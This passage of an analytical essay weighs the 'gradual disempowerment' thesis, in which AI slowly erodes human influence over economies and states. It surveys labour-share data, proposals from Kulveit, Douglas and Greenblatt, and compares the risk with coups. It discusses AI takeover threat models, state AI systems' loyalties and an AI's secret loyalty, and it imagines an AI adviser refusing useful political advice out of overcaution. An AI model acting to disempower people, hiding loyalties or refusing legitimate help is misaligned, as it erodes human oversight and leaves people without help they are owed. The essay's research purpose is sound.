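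They also disagreed about shares and taxes. Kulveit doubted that ordinary investors could keep a representative stake in a radically changing economy. He added that people would rely more on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant pointed out that losing property matters more to people who can't work. A pensioner who loses a pension may starve because they can't earn a wage, as most people who lose their savings today still can.

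The same participant noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026, which weakens the example, though most people still missed the earlier growth in its value.

Kulveit's example of empty ownership is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example shows that a formal right can become empty, but it is poor evidence that this would happen without anyone noticing.

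The hardest question is whom a government's AI systems would obey. Kulveit thinks they would probably be loyal to the institution, so politicians would end up approving whatever the systems recommended. If they obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. The critic asks why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Nobody has given a detailed answer, and several readers of the original argument wanted a concrete story in which power passes to AI rather than to shareholders or politicians.

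A planner should work out how much the scenarios overlap before assigning probabilities. Suppose someone gives gradual disempowerment a 10% chance, but 8 of those 10 percentage points come from cases where the decisive step is a takeover by misaligned AI or by a small group. If they already count those outcomes elsewhere, gradual disempowerment adds only 2 points to the total risk.

The overlap doesn't make early work less valuable, though. A measure that prevented a tenth of all these cases would remove one percentage point of risk. Crediting it with only a tenth of the 2 new points would lead the planner to undervalue it by a factor of five.

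### Will other people deal with it?

When Forethought announced its launch, a reader asked whether it would work on gradual disempowerment. A member of its team replied that the topic was in scope and some colleagues were pretty worried about it, but gave three reasons for being less convinced that the work was valuable. First, people would probably foresee the bad versions and act, especially with help from advanced AI. Second, the more likely versions might be alien without being particularly bad. Third, where the outcome would be bad, it seemed "particularly hard to steer the course of history away" from it.

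A commenter replied that many people in AI safety had not seen the problem coming, and that foreseeing it wouldn't be enough anyway because each actor would still have reasons to go along. The commenter thought the first reason amounted to assuming that other people will address any real problem. The commenter considered this problem neglected, and important enough to justify what might be a lot of work to make it tractable.

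The two nearly agree that the problem is hard to influence now. They disagree about whether to fund research that might change this, and the answer depends heavily on whether other people would make the same progress anyway. Suppose 10 units of basic research have a 10% chance of finding a method that lets a later 100 units do 5 units of good each instead of 1. The expected gain is 40 units of good, while the research money could do 10 elsewhere. But if there is an 80% chance that other people would find the method in time, the expected gain is only 8. The research is worth funding if that chance is below 75%.

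There is little sign so far that enough other people are working on it. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit and others, later published a list of research projects and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. By his last update, he had received seven. That number leaves out people who started work without contacting him, but it fits a neglected field better than a crowded one.

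The Forethought team member concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that the more likely these scenarios are, the stronger the case for having a single project, perhaps a multilateral one, develop advanced AI. This would weaken the competition that pushes everyone to hand over control, but it would also create the kind of centralised project that Forethought warns against in its work on coups.

### Workers' share of income

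If AI is making institutions less dependent on people, a fall in workers' share of national income might be a sign of it. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that the official labour share, which the government calculates differently, was also the lowest on record, at 52.8% in the second quarter.

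Most of the decline in US workers' share of income came before today's AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the labour share of business income outside farming from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, so at least 9 of the 12.5 points were lost before chatbots became popular. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes.

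Workers' share of income can also shrink without their pay falling, because profits can grow faster than pay. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of America's central bank, says that AI has displaced relatively few people so far and may even be adding jobs, though he sees signs that it is replacing some younger, less experienced workers.

Suppose a planner gives the gradual disempowerment thesis a 20% chance. If the thesis is true, they would expect a fall like this with 60% probability, and if it is false, with 50%, because the other causes would still be there. The new figures should then raise their credence only to

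$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.5}\approx23\%$$

Income is also a poor measure of influence. Profits still go to human shareholders, so a falling labour share could be a sign of power concentrating among people. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with the official series. American voters kept replacing their governments while the share fell. If it can fall this far without people losing control of the state, wages and power are less closely connected than the argument suggests.

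The indicator could also fail to warn anyone waiting for a steady decline. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that combine human and machine workers. In it, firms that mix people and AI may replace people smoothly. But if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the all-human firms.

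*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of AI can disempower people, suggests another way for the warning to fail. Workers may first have to compete with teams of people using AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still hold the jobs and earn the wages.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the share of popular culture that people create, and how complex laws have become. These would be better evidence, though someone would have to decide when an AI system has "mostly" made a decision.

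Even a good measure of present influence wouldn't show whether people could regain the influence they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A government could test this directly by trying to run an important service without AI for a week. Failure would be more informative than another one-point fall in labour's share of income.

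### What people propose to do

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and studying how to align whole societies. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Douglas thinks such limits are "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". His list of projects includes finding rules that are useful and feasible, studying how groups lost power in the past, working out what a good future with advanced AI would look like, and simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them.

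Douglas thinks a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these projects in 10 to 20 hours. This is an encouraging sign that one more person could do useful work, but most of the projects would only help people understand the problem. He expects the full version of the hardest project, a formal account of how a society and its members shape each other's values, to need help from future AI.

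Ryan Greenblatt prefers more targeted measures in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He doubts that AI would disempower all humans in this way, though he finds it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group. He spent about an hour and a half on his ranking and presents it as a quick guess.

Greenblatt's first choice is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve users well. The AI companies could still earn about as much, so they might oppose this less than releasing their models openly. A separate layer of safeguards would block uses such as making biological weapons. Readers objected that the companies would keep their most advanced models for themselves, and his answer is to press the companies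 to release models more often.

He would also give every person an AI representative and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He ranks general efforts to help people work with AI much lower, because businesses already have huge incentives to pay for that. He supports redistribution and the defence of democracy, but thinks work on them now has less leverage.

| Proposal | How it could help | Main doubt |
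|---|---|---|
| Mandatory interoperability | Many firms offer versions of the best models that serve users | Companies may keep better models for themselves |
| AI representatives | People get expert help in protecting their interests | Governments and companies will have stronger ones |
| Tax on AI use | People share the gains without working | They depend more on the state |
| Required human approval | People keep making important decisions | Rivals without the rule move faster |
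| Better indicators | People notice the problem earlier | Noticing it doesn't remove the incentives |

The tax is the clearest case for acting early. *Position* argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. If that is right, the tax is much easier to pass now than it will be when people need it most. But a later government could repeal it, so the law would also have to give someone with lasting power a reason to defend it.

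These proposals show that the problem isn't beyond human influence, but none comes with evidence of how much of the problem it would solve. The best-developed ones mainly address wealth and access to AI. Culture gets much less attention, even though the argument depends on it just as heavily.

### Leaving the problem to AI advisers

Greenblatt thinks that giving everyone an aligned AI representative to help them use the power they have now would mostly resolve the problem. It could invest their money and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a democracy. People could also have these representatives study how to align whole societies, which would make much of today's research unnecessary.

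Leaving the problem to AI advisers only works if good ones arrive before people lose their bargaining power. Suppose the advisers are equally likely to arrive in three, six or nine years, and people are equally likely to lose that power in five, eight or eleven. If the two dates are independent, the advisers come first in six of the nine combinations, or 67%. Work that made the advisers arrive two years sooner would raise this to 89%. So even someone who wants to leave the problem to AI has a reason to work on it today, if only by securing access to good advisers.

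The dates are not independent, because the same progress that makes an adviser useful also makes its user easier to replace. One reader of Greenblatt's post thought this was a fatal problem. The reader argued that while AI is weak, skilled people with large legal departments will use it better than everyone else, and that by the time it is strong enough that skill doesn't matter, most people will have nothing left to bargain with. Another reader replied that the powerful are divided, so rival parties and companies often need public support against one another, and good advice could help people take advantage of that.

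Unequal computing power is harder to fix. One commenter imagined being represented by a single older model while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a better one, and expected the representative to end up agreeing with whatever the government wanted. Giving both sides the same model wouldn't fix this if one side could pay for far more copies.

An AI adviser may also refuse to give the advice that matters. A sceptic imagines one that politely tells its user that only a massive reform of government would help, then says it can't assist with anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead. Users may also prefer not to think about disempowerment. An obedient adviser will respect that, so developers would have to decide how hard it should press warnings on people who don't want them.

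Future advisers could still do much of the research, probably better than people can today. They are much less likely to solve the incentive problem. Even if every company in the ten-company example had an excellent adviser that explained the whole situation, each would still gain by going ahead. The advisers would have to negotiate a binding agreement, and somebody would have to enforce it.

### How the difficulties differ from those of a coup

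Gradual disempowerment and a seizure of power are hard to influence for different reasons.

| Source of difficulty | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome | Competition favours it everywhere, but people still have votes, wages and property | Nearly fixed once one group has an overwhelming lead |
| No known method | The main difficulty: no plan covers the whole problem | Several partial methods exist, such as audits |
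| Opponents | Few people want the result, but many profit from each step | A few determined people who may hide their plans |
| Too little time | Possibly years, with no clear deadline | Possibly days once it begins |

Not knowing how to influence a problem is a better reason to fund research on it than facing determined opponents. Publicizing gradual disempowerment is also safer than publicizing coups, because people already know how to replace expensive workers with cheaper machines. Few people want the final result, so a campaign against it could attract companies and politicians who would fight any restriction aimed at them alone.

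Stopping one person or company does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment than to prevent a coup. An audit that exposes an AI's secret loyalty may stop a coup, but a company that keeps its human managers may only lose business to competitors that replace theirs. Small projects against gradual disempowerment are therefore most useful if they produce knowledge, rules or agreements that many others can adopt.

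Some remedies for gradual disempowerment increase the risk of dictatorship. A government that collects most of the country's income from AI companies and pays it out to everyone is a very attractive target for a would-be dictator, who could threaten to stop the payments. Giving citizens their own shares in AI companies would leave less money under the government's direct control, though citizens would still need courts willing to protect those shares from the government.
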